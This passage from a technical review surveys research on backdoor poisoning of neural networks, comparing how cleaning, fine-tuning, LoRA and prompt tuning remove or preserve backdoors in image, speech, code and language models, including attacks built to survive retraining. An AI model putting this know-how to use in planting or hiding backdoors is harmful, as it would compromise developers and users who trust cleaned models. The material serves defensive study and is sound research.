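Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) compare the methods most directly in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, then retrained them on about 1,000 held-out clean images. They used four attacks: one adds a small checkerboard patch, one blends a faint cartoon over the whole picture, one hides a different invisible pattern in each image, and one is a clean-label attack. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

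The poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 20%, or to 10% for the clean-label attack, which can only use images from the attacker's target class. At the high rates (5% and above for the clean-label attack, 10% and above for the other three), linear probing cut attack success to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. It did better than full fine-tuning on both measures. At lower rates both methods failed. The table averages the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

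| Retraining on clean images | Head at the start | Weights trained | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | Poisoned head | Head | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | Poisoned head | All | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, re-initialised head | Random head | All | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Frozen random head | Random head | Encoder | 15.1% | 91.8% |

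Linear probing normally means training a new head, but Min and colleagues use the term for continuing to train the poisoned one. They did not report results for a new head on a frozen poisoned encoder, which is the version closest to the sign developer's situation. Their 90.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a backdoor survives ordinary linear probing.

The results also vary widely around the averages. Re-initialising the head before full fine-tuning cut the patch attack's success from 99.8% to 16.7% at a 1% poisoning rate, but only to 79.3% at 0.5%. With the frozen random head, the clean-label attack still succeeded 65% of the time at a 1% rate but 22% at 0.5%, so less poison did not always make a backdoor harder to remove.

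*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of cleaning methods, found a similar contrast between two set-ups. It counted a backdoor as cleared when attack success fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning cleared a patch backdoor in all 11 runs of a set-up with 10% poisoning, but in only 1 of 8 runs of another with 5%. The set-ups also used different networks and training settings, so the poisoning rate may not fully explain the difference.

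Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is cleaned. They applied the same cleaning methods to poisoned models and to matching models that had never been poisoned. The unpoisoned models usually lost accuracy too, from 0.13 points with fine-tuning to 5.7 points with a more elaborate method called I-BAU. Some apparent gains were also misleading, because a widely used benchmark had trained certain poisoned models without ever lowering the learning rate. For one such attack, fine-tuning and two related methods raised even the unpoisoned models' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. With the usual learning-rate schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points.

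The accuracy column in the table above has no such control. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points with the frozen random head, but a clean network would probably lose accuracy too if its encoder had to fit a head like that.

### Separate clusters and mixed ones

Surprisingly, a more heavily poisoned model is easier to clean, which Min and colleagues attribute to where triggered images fall in feature space. At high poisoning rates, they argue, triggered images form their own cluster, and the head can learn to stop assigning that cluster to the attacker's class. At low rates, triggered images mix with genuine members of the class. The encoder then has to change, because no change to the head can reject the triggered images without also rejecting the genuine ones.

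They don't say why the rate has this effect, but the number of triggered images may be the reason. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at a 10% rate the attacker's class contains about as many triggered images as genuine ones. That gives the network plenty of examples from which to learn separate features for the trigger. With 250 or 500 triggered images, it may be easier to push them towards features the class already uses.

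This account might also explain why poisoning more pictures did not consistently strengthen Salman and colleagues' yellow-square backdoor after transfer. With few poisoned pictures, the trigger would activate features of a real class, which new heads also use.

The visual evidence for the account is weak. It consists of t-SNE plots, which reduce each image's 512 features to two coordinates in a way meant to keep similar images close together. In the plots for the blended cartoon, the triggered images stand apart from the attacker's class at a 10% poisoning rate and overlap with it at 1%. But t-SNE distorts distances, and two groups that overlap in two dimensions can be perfectly separable in 512. Training a linear classifier to distinguish the triggered images from the genuine ones, and reporting its accuracy, would be a more direct test.

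Separate clusters also can't fully explain why linear probing worked at high learning rates. Suppose the encoder represents the sticker only in feature 2, and the poisoned head's weights are (1, 2). Clean signs have a zero in feature 2, so clean training would leave its weight unchanged. Clean images can correct that weight only if they vary at least a little along the trigger's direction. That is plausible in a real network with 512 features, especially at the high rates used for probing.

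The retraining results are better evidence. Re-initialising the head and freezing it at random values both force the encoder to change, and both reduced attack success at low poisoning rates. After training with a frozen random head, the plots also showed the triggered images separated from the attacker's class.

Still, a large change to the encoder might damage a backdoor whether or not the backdoor's features were mixed with those of a class. The method that removed the most of the backdoor also lowered clean accuracy the most, which is consistent with general damage to the encoder.

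Results on traffic signs also fit the account poorly. On GTSRB, a collection of German signs in 43 classes, average attack success was still 43.9% with the frozen random head and 67.0% after full fine-tuning with a re-initialised head. With both methods, attack success rose again as training continued. Min and colleagues take this to mean that the networks were gradually recovering their old backdoor features. This could happen if the trigger and a real class share part of the encoder, because clean images of that class would then strengthen the shared part. Moving a network away from the old features once may not be enough if ordinary training tends to restore them.

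### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues therefore designed a method that keeps pushing throughout training. Feature Shift Tuning starts with a random head and updates every weight, but adds a penalty for resembling the old head. With w_old for the poisoned head and α for the strength of the penalty, it chooses φ and w to minimise

average of loss(w · φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α (w · w_old), subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖.

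The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images. The second is large when the new head points the same way as the old one, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Since the defender has no triggered images, the method uses the old head as a stand-in for the features the backdoor relies on. As the head turns away from its old direction, the encoder has to move the features of clean images to match.

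After every step, the method rescales the new head to the old head's length, so training can't keep lowering the penalty by making the head longer. If the old head has length 2 and α is 0.2, the penalty stays between −0.8 and +0.8, depending on the angle between the heads. Without rescaling, a head of length 20 pointing the opposite way would bring the penalty down to −8, and a longer one would lower it further, so the penalty could outweigh the classification loss. Rescaling also made training settle faster.

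The table shows the average results. For Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers took a Swin Transformer pretrained on clean ImageNet and planted the backdoor while fine-tuning it.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| GTSRB | 82.1% | 0.4% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.4% | 0.2% | 85.2% | 79.7% |

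On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the method removed more of the attack than the frozen random head and had higher clean accuracy, so general damage to the network can't fully explain its success. It took 10 passes through the clean images on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for the simpler methods, and attack success stayed below 2% overall with only 50 clean images. It also worked against attacks designed to mix triggered and genuine features.

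The penalty was not always necessary on larger networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, full fine-tuning with a re-initialised head reduced attack success to 1.9% without it and kept slightly more accuracy (80.4%). On CIFAR-100, the two methods were practically equal, with attack success of 0.38% and 0.34%. The encoder in these tests had learned its main features from clean data before the attacker poisoned it, so the result may not hold for an encoder poisoned from the start.

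How well the method works also depends on the design of the head. The image network VGG19-BN ends in several linear layers, and applying the penalty only to the last one failed. Applying it to all of them reduced average attack success to 6.2%.

In the worked example, the method can leave the trigger harmful in a different way. The poisoned encoder has the trigger column (3, 1), and the old head is (1, 0). The loss is lowest when the head is reversed to (−1, 0) and the encoder gives stop signs −1 on feature 1 and speed-limit signs +1. Clean signs then score correctly, but the trigger column is still (3, 1) because no clean sign has a sticker and the penalty applies only to the head.

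A speed-limit sign with the sticker now has 1 + 3 = 4 on feature 1 and scores −4, so the classifier gets it right. But a stop sign with the sticker has −1 + 3 = 2 and scores −2, so the classifier calls it a speed-limit sign. The original attack has failed completely, but the sticker still causes errors. Min and colleagues measured only how often models assigned triggered images to the attacker's class, so their results don't show whether a similar reversal happens in real networks.

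### Backdoors that return

A network with a low attack success rate can also have a backdoor that is easy to restore. The same group tested this in a follow-up paper, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024). They cleaned poisoned CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, including their own, and then retrained each network briefly on 1,000 images. Between 1 and 10 of those images, depending on the attack, carried the original trigger and the attacker's label.

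| Network, originally poisoned at 5% unless stated | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6–0.9% | 0.2–8.1% |
| Cleaned with Feature Shift Tuning | 0.4–0.8% | 85.5–100% |
| Cleaned using the real trigger | 0.5–3.4% | 0.4–4.9% |

Never-poisoned networks learned almost nothing about the backdoor from the same few images, so the cleaned networks must have kept something that made it easy to relearn. This difference depends on using very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues note that a never-poisoned network would also have learned the backdoor from 10 images with the patch, instead of the 5 they used.

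This matters to the sign developer if the attacker can tamper with both datasets. A network that someone has cleaned and declared safe could regain its backdoor if a few of the 2,000 new photographs had the same sticker and the wrong label. The experiments kept the same classes throughout, so they don't show how easily this would happen with new classes.

The last row of the table describes an ideal defender who knows the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with correct labels. Salman and colleagues' repair for the yellow square worked on the same principle. Afterward, the network was resistant to relearning its old response to the trigger, perhaps because it had learned to ignore the trigger as well as losing that response.

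Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned and cleaned networks in different proportions to see why the other methods left the backdoor so easy to restore. After ordinary cleaning, attack success rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the poisoned network. With the ideal defender's network, it stayed low until the poisoned share passed about 80%. Ordinary cleaning had apparently stopped soon after the attack ceased to work, leaving the weights close to values at which it still worked.

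The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, computes each training step at a point partway back towards the poisoned network, where the backdoor is more active. It uses an approximate trigger reconstructed from the network, because the defender doesn't have the real one. On CIFAR-10 networks with a 5% poisoning rate, average attack success after retraining was 4.6%, compared with 2.2% for the ideal defender. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

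More recent cleaning methods also leave backdoors that can be restored. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that briefly retraining cleaned networks on a few poisoned images restored attack success to above 80% in most of their tests, while networks that had never been poisoned resisted the same retraining. They argue that complete removal requires training examples that closely match the backdoor's features but barely interfere with the clean task. Ordinary clean images do not meet the first condition because they lack the trigger. Their method generates altered images to meet both conditions, and they report that it removes backdoors almost completely and keeps attack success low after attempts to restore them.

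The problem affects large vision-language models as well as image classifiers. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), attacks on models cleaned by pruning regained a high success rate after the models were trained on as few as 50 poisoned examples. Removing the weight directions that the backdoor used slowed its return substantially. The comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so some of the apparent return may have been the models learning the backdoor from the new examples.

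### Other triggers for the same backdoor

An attacker usually loses access to the weights once the developer has the model, and so cannot retrain it, but can still change the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10 networks cleaned with Feature Shift Tuning, average attack success rose from 2.4% to 96.5% when the attacker could see the weights.

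The control result makes this much less alarming. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input, known as adversarial perturbations, can fool any image network, poisoned or not. The same search succeeded 85% of the time on never-poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, against an average of 94% on cleaned ones. When the attacker could only submit images and see the scores, the figures were 57% and 60%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore needed no leftover backdoor. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the search succeeded on 40% of attempts for never-poisoned networks and 71% for cleaned ones when the weights were visible. This is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained.

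Zhu, Liang and Wu also measured how much of each backdoor remained after cleaning. They identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and compared their activity on triggered images before and after cleaning, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the poisoned one scores 1. Networks cleaned with Feature Shift Tuning still had notably high scores. They suggest that this method mainly interrupts the backdoor's effect by re-initialising the last layers, while other methods remove more of the neurons' response to the trigger. In the worked example, the method also left the trigger column intact and changed only how the head used it.

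Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a backdoor is a region of feature space that many different patterns can reach, including the original trigger. The feature-collision attacks make this plausible. The researchers measured how the trigger shifts a poisoned network's features on average. Moving the features of clean images in that direction, without any trigger, raised the probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

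The researchers then searched for changes to each image that would produce both the attacker's class and a shift in that direction. The tests below used CIFAR-10 networks that they had cleaned with two published methods. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

| Cleaning method | Original trigger after cleaning | Alternative triggers after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, which fine-tunes while disturbing the neurons | 9–21% | 74–87% |
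| NAD, which fine-tunes towards a clean network's activity | 8–10% | 63–85% |

The original trigger no longer worked, or barely did, but other changes to the image still produced the attacker's class. It is less certain that they did so through the old backdoor. Abad and colleagues optimised a separate change for each image, which gives the search more freedom than a single sticker would. They also did not report the same search on never-poisoned networks. That control could matter a lot, since Zhu, Liang and Wu measured 85% on such networks.

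Requiring the shift to follow the backdoor's direction makes the old backdoor a more likely explanation, but doesn't rule out others. Min and colleagues believe that at low poisoning rates, the trigger moves images towards the ordinary features of the attacker's class. If so, a change that made the network represent an image as more like that class would move its features in the same direction.

Abad and colleagues also trained poisoned networks on images with the original trigger and correct labels. This mostly neutralised the original trigger, but alternative triggers often still worked. The ideal defender in the retraining experiments had used the same remedy and seemed to remove the backdoor permanently. These results are compatible because the retraining experiments only measured how easily a network relearned its old trigger, which never-poisoned networks did not learn easily. Abad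 and colleagues tested whether any small change to an image could produce the attacker's class, which is often possible even in unpoisoned networks.

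## Experiments on which layers hold the poison

Researchers can find out which layers a backdoor depends on by freezing some layers, retraining the others on clean data, and testing the trigger again. If the attack still works, the frozen layers were enough to preserve the backdoor. They can also keep some layers clean and train the rest on poisoned data to see where the network can learn a backdoor.

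A failed attack is harder to interpret. Layers work in sequence, so changing an early layer alters the input to every later one, and the backdoor may stop working even though the weights that hold it are intact. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports an example in which weights from a clean fine-tuned model were copied into thirteen layers of backdoored models, below the layers where the backdoor had been placed. This disabled the backdoor in 4 of 8 cases. Random noise of the same size in the same layers disabled it in none.

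### A backdoor for a class the encoder has never seen

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces the latent backdoor, an attack that relies on the layers developers usually freeze. The attacker picks a class that the encoder's original task lacks but a later developer will probably add, such as the American stop sign for a network trained on German signs. The attacker then trains the encoder so that any image with the trigger has nearly the same features, at one internal layer, as real pictures of that class. Testing the original classifier can't reveal the attack, because its head has no output for the class. The developer completes the backdoor by training a new head to recognise stop signs.

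To see why freezing preserves it, write h for the layers up to the one where the features match and g for all the layers after it. The network's output is g(h(x)). If x_c is a real picture of the attacker's class, the attacker has arranged that

h(T(x)) ≈ h(x_c), and therefore g(h(T(x))) ≈ g(h(x_c)).

This holds for almost any g that the developer might train, as long as h stays frozen. A classifier that recognises real stop signs will also see one in a speed-limit sign with the sticker. (The linear encoder in the worked example couldn't do this. There the sticker adds the same shift to every input, whereas a latent backdoor also has to suppress whatever the image really shows.)

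The table gives the results on four tasks. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the new classifier assigns to the attacker's class.

| New task | Encoder's original task | Layers frozen | Attack success | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 | Digits 0–4 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | German traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
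| Faces | Other people's faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | Faces | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The digit and iris tests use linear probing, while the other two retrain the last two layers. The face classifier was 5.6 percentage points less accurate with the poisoned encoder than with the clean one, enough for a developer to notice if they had a clean encoder to compare. Yao and colleagues nonetheless describe accuracy with the two encoders as comparable.

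The attacker used at most 50 pictures of the chosen class. With only one picture, average success ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces. In a more realistic test, the researchers prepared the encoder with phone photos they took of stop signs, and the attack on the American sign classifier still succeeded every time. On the sign task, random trigger patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with 100% for a pattern fitted to the encoder.

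### Why retraining earlier layers removed it completely

In the face task, the features matched at layer 14 of 16. Yao and colleagues varied how many of the first layers the developer froze, and attack success fell to 0% when the developer retrained any layer before the fourteenth. Clean accuracy also fell as more layers were retrained, because about 6,000 photographs of 65 people were too few for a network of that size. Yao and colleagues expect most developers who rely on transfer learning to face the same problem.

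Salman and colleagues' yellow square, by contrast, still caused extra errors after full fine-tuning. One reason for the difference may be that the latent backdoor works only if images with the trigger have features that match those of one particular class. Clean training includes no triggered images, so nothing maintains that match once the layers start to change. The yellow square, which came from poisoned data alone, only had to disturb some features that the new task used.

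The two studies also measured success differently. Yao and colleagues counted only triggered faces that the classifier identified as the chosen person, while Salman and colleagues counted any wrong answer.

The success rate can also drop suddenly even when the network changes gradually. In the worked example with a weak poison, full fine-tuning cut the sticker's contribution to the score only from 1.2 to 0.94, but that was enough to correct the answer. If every sign behaved this way, attack success would fall from 100% to 0%.

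The choice of layer 14 partly reflects the limits of the method. In all four tasks, the earliest layer at which the attack worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the one just after it. Earlier layers output far more numbers (about 25,000 in the face network), and the search for suitable weights often failed there. Yao and colleagues think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed at an earlier layer, and the developer would then have to retrain more of the network to remove the backdoor.

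### Upper and lower layers in BERT

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) studied how poisoning affects layers at different depths in BERT, a language model with 12 main layers that developers usually adapt by full fine-tuning. The attacker trains BERT on poisoned text containing a rare trigger string, such as "cf", then releases the weights. In standard poisoning, the training loss depends only on the last layer's output.

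The researchers compared the model's features for a sentence containing the trigger with those for the same sentence containing a different rare string. With a standard attack, the features used for classification differed mainly in the upper layers. They argue that fine-tuning on clean data changes these layers, where the backdoor is, more than the others. To test this, they made a second version of the attack that also poisons the early layers.

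The table shows attack success after full fine-tuning on clean text, when the attacker used the same dataset as the developer. Attack success is the share of texts from the other class that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

| Target data | Never poisoned | Standard poisoning | Poisoning at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 8.9% | 12.0% | 56.5% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 8.6% | 17.7% | 44.0% |
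| Spam (Lingspam) | 0.7% | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.4% | 33.6% | 48.4% |

Poisoning the early layers helped the backdoor survive fine-tuning in three of the four cases. The researchers also read a prediction from each layer of a fine-tuned model and found that the backdoor had weakened only in the top few. Both results support their account, but Lingspam doesn't fit it well, since standard poisoning survived there just as often.

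The learning rate also had a large effect. On the short reviews, both versions of the attack survived fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00002. Success for the standard version fell below 50% at 0.00007, and the 12.0% in the table comes from a rate of 0.0001. Li, Song and colleagues give 0.00002 to 0.00005 as the normal range for BERT, so the film-review results come from fine-tuning at an unusually high rate. A developer could update every layer at an ordinary rate and still leave most of a standard backdoor in place.

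More recent work on larger language models also points to the later layers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) cites one study that found backdoors concentrated in the middle-to-late layers, and another that found them mainly in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each word separately. But its own experiment, on a backdoor in Gemma-2B that appears only when a user rounds the weights to save memory, suggests that a backdoor can be spread more widely. The researchers corrected only the early, middle or late third of the layers at a time, and in every case a stronger correction lowered attack success.

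### Freezing the parts of a speech model

A speech language model has three parts. An audio encoder turns sound into features, a small connector translates those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained different combinations of these parts and froze the rest.

The trigger was the click of a typewriter key. In one attack, the attacker wanted the model to transcribe any recording with clicks as a fixed sentence, and in another, to label the speaker as angry. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training recordings for transcription and 7.5% for emotion. Attack success is the share of triggered recordings that produce the attacker's output. In the table, a part of the model marked "poisoned data" or "clean data" was trained on that data during the experiment. A frozen part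 came from an earlier model, either clean or poisoned.

| Encoder | Connector | Language model | Attack success, transcription | Attack success, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Poisoned data | Poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Frozen, clean | Poisoned data | Poisoned data | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Poisoned data | Frozen, clean | Poisoned data | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Poisoned data | Poisoned data | Frozen, clean | 97.2% | 84.0% |
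| Poisoned data | Frozen, clean | Frozen, clean | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Frozen, clean | Poisoned data | Frozen, clean | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Frozen, clean | Frozen, clean | Poisoned data | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Frozen, poisoned | Clean data | Clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Clean data | Frozen, poisoned | Clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Clean data | Clean data | Frozen, poisoned | 0.0% | 17.2% |

**Poison in the new training data.** Freezing a clean encoder gave little protection when the connector and the language model both trained on poisoned recordings. In a clean model, the click barely changed the features, so a linear head would have struggled to use it, but the connector is a small three-layer network and can amplify a slight difference. When only the language model trained on poison, the transcription attack failed completely, but the emotion attack still worked more than half the time. A frozen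 clean encoder therefore protects less when the developer trains something more powerful than a linear head on top of it.

**Poison inherited from an earlier model.** The last three rows resemble pretraining poison because the developer reuses one poisoned part and trains the rest on clean recordings. The backdoor clearly survived only in the encoder, and only for emotion. The dataset has six emotions, so the 17% and 19% are close to chance. Fortier and colleagues also tested the poisoned encoder in attacks on gender and age prediction, and both attacks failed.

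To find out where the attacks stopped, they measured the trigger shift as the cosine similarity between a recording's features with and without the click. It is 1 if the click doesn't change the features' direction. After the poisoned encoder, the similarity was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. After the connector, which had been trained on clean recordings, it was back to almost 1 for transcription, gender and age, but only 0.93 for emotion.

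The encoder that reacted most strongly to the click thus produced no working attack. It still carried the poison, but the click moved its features in directions that the new connector barely used. Similarly, in one case in the worked example, the sticker moved only a feature that the new head did not use.

Fortier and colleagues suggest that emotion was different because its labels are ambiguous. A recording could sound either fearful or angry, so clean training does less to correct the attacker's label, whereas a false transcription contradicts the recording. This explanation is plausible, but the transcription and emotion tests also used different datasets and poisoning rates, and the transcription attack repeated the click throughout the recording. The experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of these other differences.

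Two experiments froze a poisoned encoder and got different results. In the latent backdoor experiment, the attacker had matched the trigger's features to a class that the new layers would learn, and the attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. In the other, the encoder had trained on poisoned recordings without this matching, and the attack failed on three of four tasks.

### Encoders prepared to survive fine-tuning

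A latent backdoor stops working if the developer retrains the layers that hold it. More recent attacks are designed with that retraining in mind. In each study below, the attacker controls the weights of an encoder that developers download, and the developers' own data are clean.

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) aim to build a backdoor that works from the start and survives later training. In their main tests, they try to make CLIP label any image containing the trigger as a banana.

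In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues instead want the encoder to ignore the trigger at release and respond to it only after the developer has adapted the encoder. Their attacker has a public dataset and doesn't know the developer's task. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues also want fine-tuning to activate the backdoor, but their attacker has to anticipate the type of task and one of its classes, and needs some similar images.

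All three studies measure the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

| Study | Test | Adaptation | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Same task as before, CLIP | Fine-tuning on clean data | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Five new image datasets, CLIP | LoRA | 0.1–0.6% | 99.2–99.7% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | New classes of object (Caltech101), CLIP | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 96.5% |
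| Jin and colleagues | Satellite images (RESISC), ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 0.01% | 87.1% |

These results show that full fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor designed to survive it. However, some rows describe harder tests than others.

Liang and colleagues kept the task the same, so their test is closer to the cleaning experiments than to a move to a new task. They also prove that, under assumptions about the region around the poisoned weights, the clean and backdoor gradients do not oppose each other in that region. By the gradient-angle rule, small training steps on clean data would then not weaken the backdoor.

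Li, Wang and colleagues did test full fine-tuning on new classes, but the attacker had prepared the encoder on the other half of the same dataset's classes. Their tests on entirely new datasets used LoRA. Their target was the first class in each dataset, and it is unclear how an attacker who knew nothing about the task would choose it. The trigger is also a faint pattern fitted to the model, and they give no success rate for such a pattern on an adapted encoder that was never poisoned. Zhu, Liang and Wu's results on never-poisoned networks show why that control matters.

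Jin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on full fine-tuning for a new task. Their encoder was first trained on ImageNet, and the attacker's class was "parking lot", one of 45 in the satellite dataset. They also ran older attacks in the same test. After full fine-tuning, a latent backdoor had a success rate of only 2.3%, about the share of pictures that show parking lots. This agrees with the earlier finding that it doesn't survive retraining. The most successful older attack reached 22.4%.

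The attack also worked when the developer used a different collection of satellite images that included parking lots. It succeeded 94% of the time with a ResNet-50, 61% with CLIP and 56% with DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. These figures include pictures that truly belong to the attacker's class. Excluding these, and any others that the model already assigned to that class without the trigger, lowers the rates to 87%, 49% and 40%. The exclusions matter even more when there are only two classes. On images of lymph-node tissue, a latent backdoor appeared to succeed 57% of the time, but it changed the model's classification of only 1.9% of the pictures that remained after the exclusions.

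In a test with digits, the attacker prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers. When the developer fine-tuned it on similar photographs, the attack succeeded 45% of the time by the stricter count. Success fell to 0.04% when the developer used handwritten digits instead, even though the ten classes were the same. The attacker therefore has to guess what the developer's images look like as well as their labels.

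Jin and colleagues found that encoders that had learned the satellite task better before release generally kept more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). This agrees with the linear theory, in which training changes an encoder less if it already suits the new task. But suiting the task can't be the only requirement, because another attack stayed below 20% even though its encoder had also learned much of the task.

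Encoders for computer code have the same weakness. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, presented at the 2026 ICSE software engineering conference, studies an attacker who releases a poisoned encoder to developers, who then fine-tune it on clean data. Across three pretrained models and three programming tasks, the attack succeeded 91.62% of the time on average after fine-tuning, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26%.

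### What poisoned data alone have done

The review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training as well as the data. The prepared encoders above are examples. Two of the studies above also tested simpler attacks that rely on poisoned examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues tried two such attacks on CLIP. One adds a visible patch, and the other blends a pattern over the whole picture. Each table cell shows attack success before and after the developer adapted the encoder to a new dataset with LoRA.

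| New dataset | Visible patch | Blended pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% → 4.5% | 99.96% → 28.7% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% → 20.6% | 99.9% → 32.9% |
| Food101 | 99.8% → 40.2% | 98.8% → 44.8% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% → 57.0% | 99.0% → 86.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% → 63.6% | 99.2% → 64.6% |

Every backdoor weakened, though by very different amounts. Backdoors survived better when the attacker's data came from the same source as the developer's. When the attacker had half of Caltech101's classes and the developer had the other half, the patch still succeeded 78.5% of the time after adaptation, compared with 4.5% in the table.

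An attacker who controls only the training data might do almost as well as one who also controls the training process. Liang and colleagues took a clean CLIP model and trained it further on 500,000 captioned images, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.3%). After fine-tuning on clean data, the success rate of a simple patch fell from 97.0% to 64.5%. Their own attack, without the two parts that require control of training, fell only from 98.9% to 93.4%, compared with 99.99% for the full attack. But they had fitted the trigger to the same starting model and added the poison late in training, so a few doctored images in a dataset used from the beginning might be less effective.

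Surprisingly, linear probing cut the simple patch's success on ImageNet to 0.2%, while fine-tuning left it at 64.5%. The encoder was frozen during probing, so the drop must come from replacing CLIP's written descriptions with a new head. Carlini and Terzis had seen the same contrast. The full BadCLIP++ attack, which brings triggered images closer to the features of the attacker's class, still succeeded 87.4% of the time with the new head.

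A test on house numbers suggests that the simple patch could still do damage after linear probing. That task has no banana class, so Liang and colleagues counted every wrong answer. The probed classifier got about 41% of ordinary images wrong and 87% of those with the patch. BadCLIP++ caused slightly fewer errors (85%) but sent more of its images to a single class. Liang and colleagues did not report the error rate for a clean encoder shown the same patch, so some of the increase may come from the patch covering part of the digits.

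## Evidence from language models

A language model usually keeps its output layer, or head, when its task changes. This layer scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the same tokens serve for summarising contracts, writing code or answering medical questions. Developers normally adapt such a model by training it on examples of good answers. Most either update every weight or train a small number of added ones, and they rarely consider linear probing.

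People often choose a fine-tuning method based on how much computing power it needs. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) describe full fine-tuning of large models as almost infeasible for anyone with limited computing power. They asked whether parameter-efficient methods leave more of a backdoor in place than full fine-tuning does.

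### LoRA and prompt tuning

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen matrix W. For an input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to

Wx + BAx.

B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did when the developer downloaded it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. A matrix in one of its feed-forward blocks can be 9,728 by 2,560, or 24,903,680 weights. LoRA of width 8 would use 8 × 2,560 = 20,480 weights in A and 9,728 × 8 = 77,824 in B, for a total of 98,304, about 0.4% of the number in the original matrix.

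Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few lists of numbers, which the model processes as if they were extra words before the user's text. Each token enters this Qwen3 model as 2,560 numbers, so 20 extra "words" would add only 51,200 trainable numbers in total. A variant, P-tuning v1, produces the extra words with a small additional network, and P-tuning v2 trains more numbers by adding them at every layer.

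All these methods leave the poisoned weights unchanged. LoRA can offset part of their effect, while prompt tuning can only change the input they process.

### The same backdoor under different tuning methods

Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in three language models by training them on poisoned text. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, and a particular sentence structure. Attack success is the share of reviews with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

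The table gives the results for LLaMA, the largest of the three models. The attacker used a different collection of film reviews from the user's in the first three rows, and had the user's own dataset in the last three.

| Trigger | Attacker's data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Other reviews | 33.66% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | Other reviews | 14.19% | 100% | 100% |
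| Sentence structure | Other reviews | 47.19% | 70.85% | 95.05% |
| Rare word | The user's reviews | 35.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | The user's reviews | 99.67% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | The user's reviews | 92.30% | 98.57% | 99.56% |

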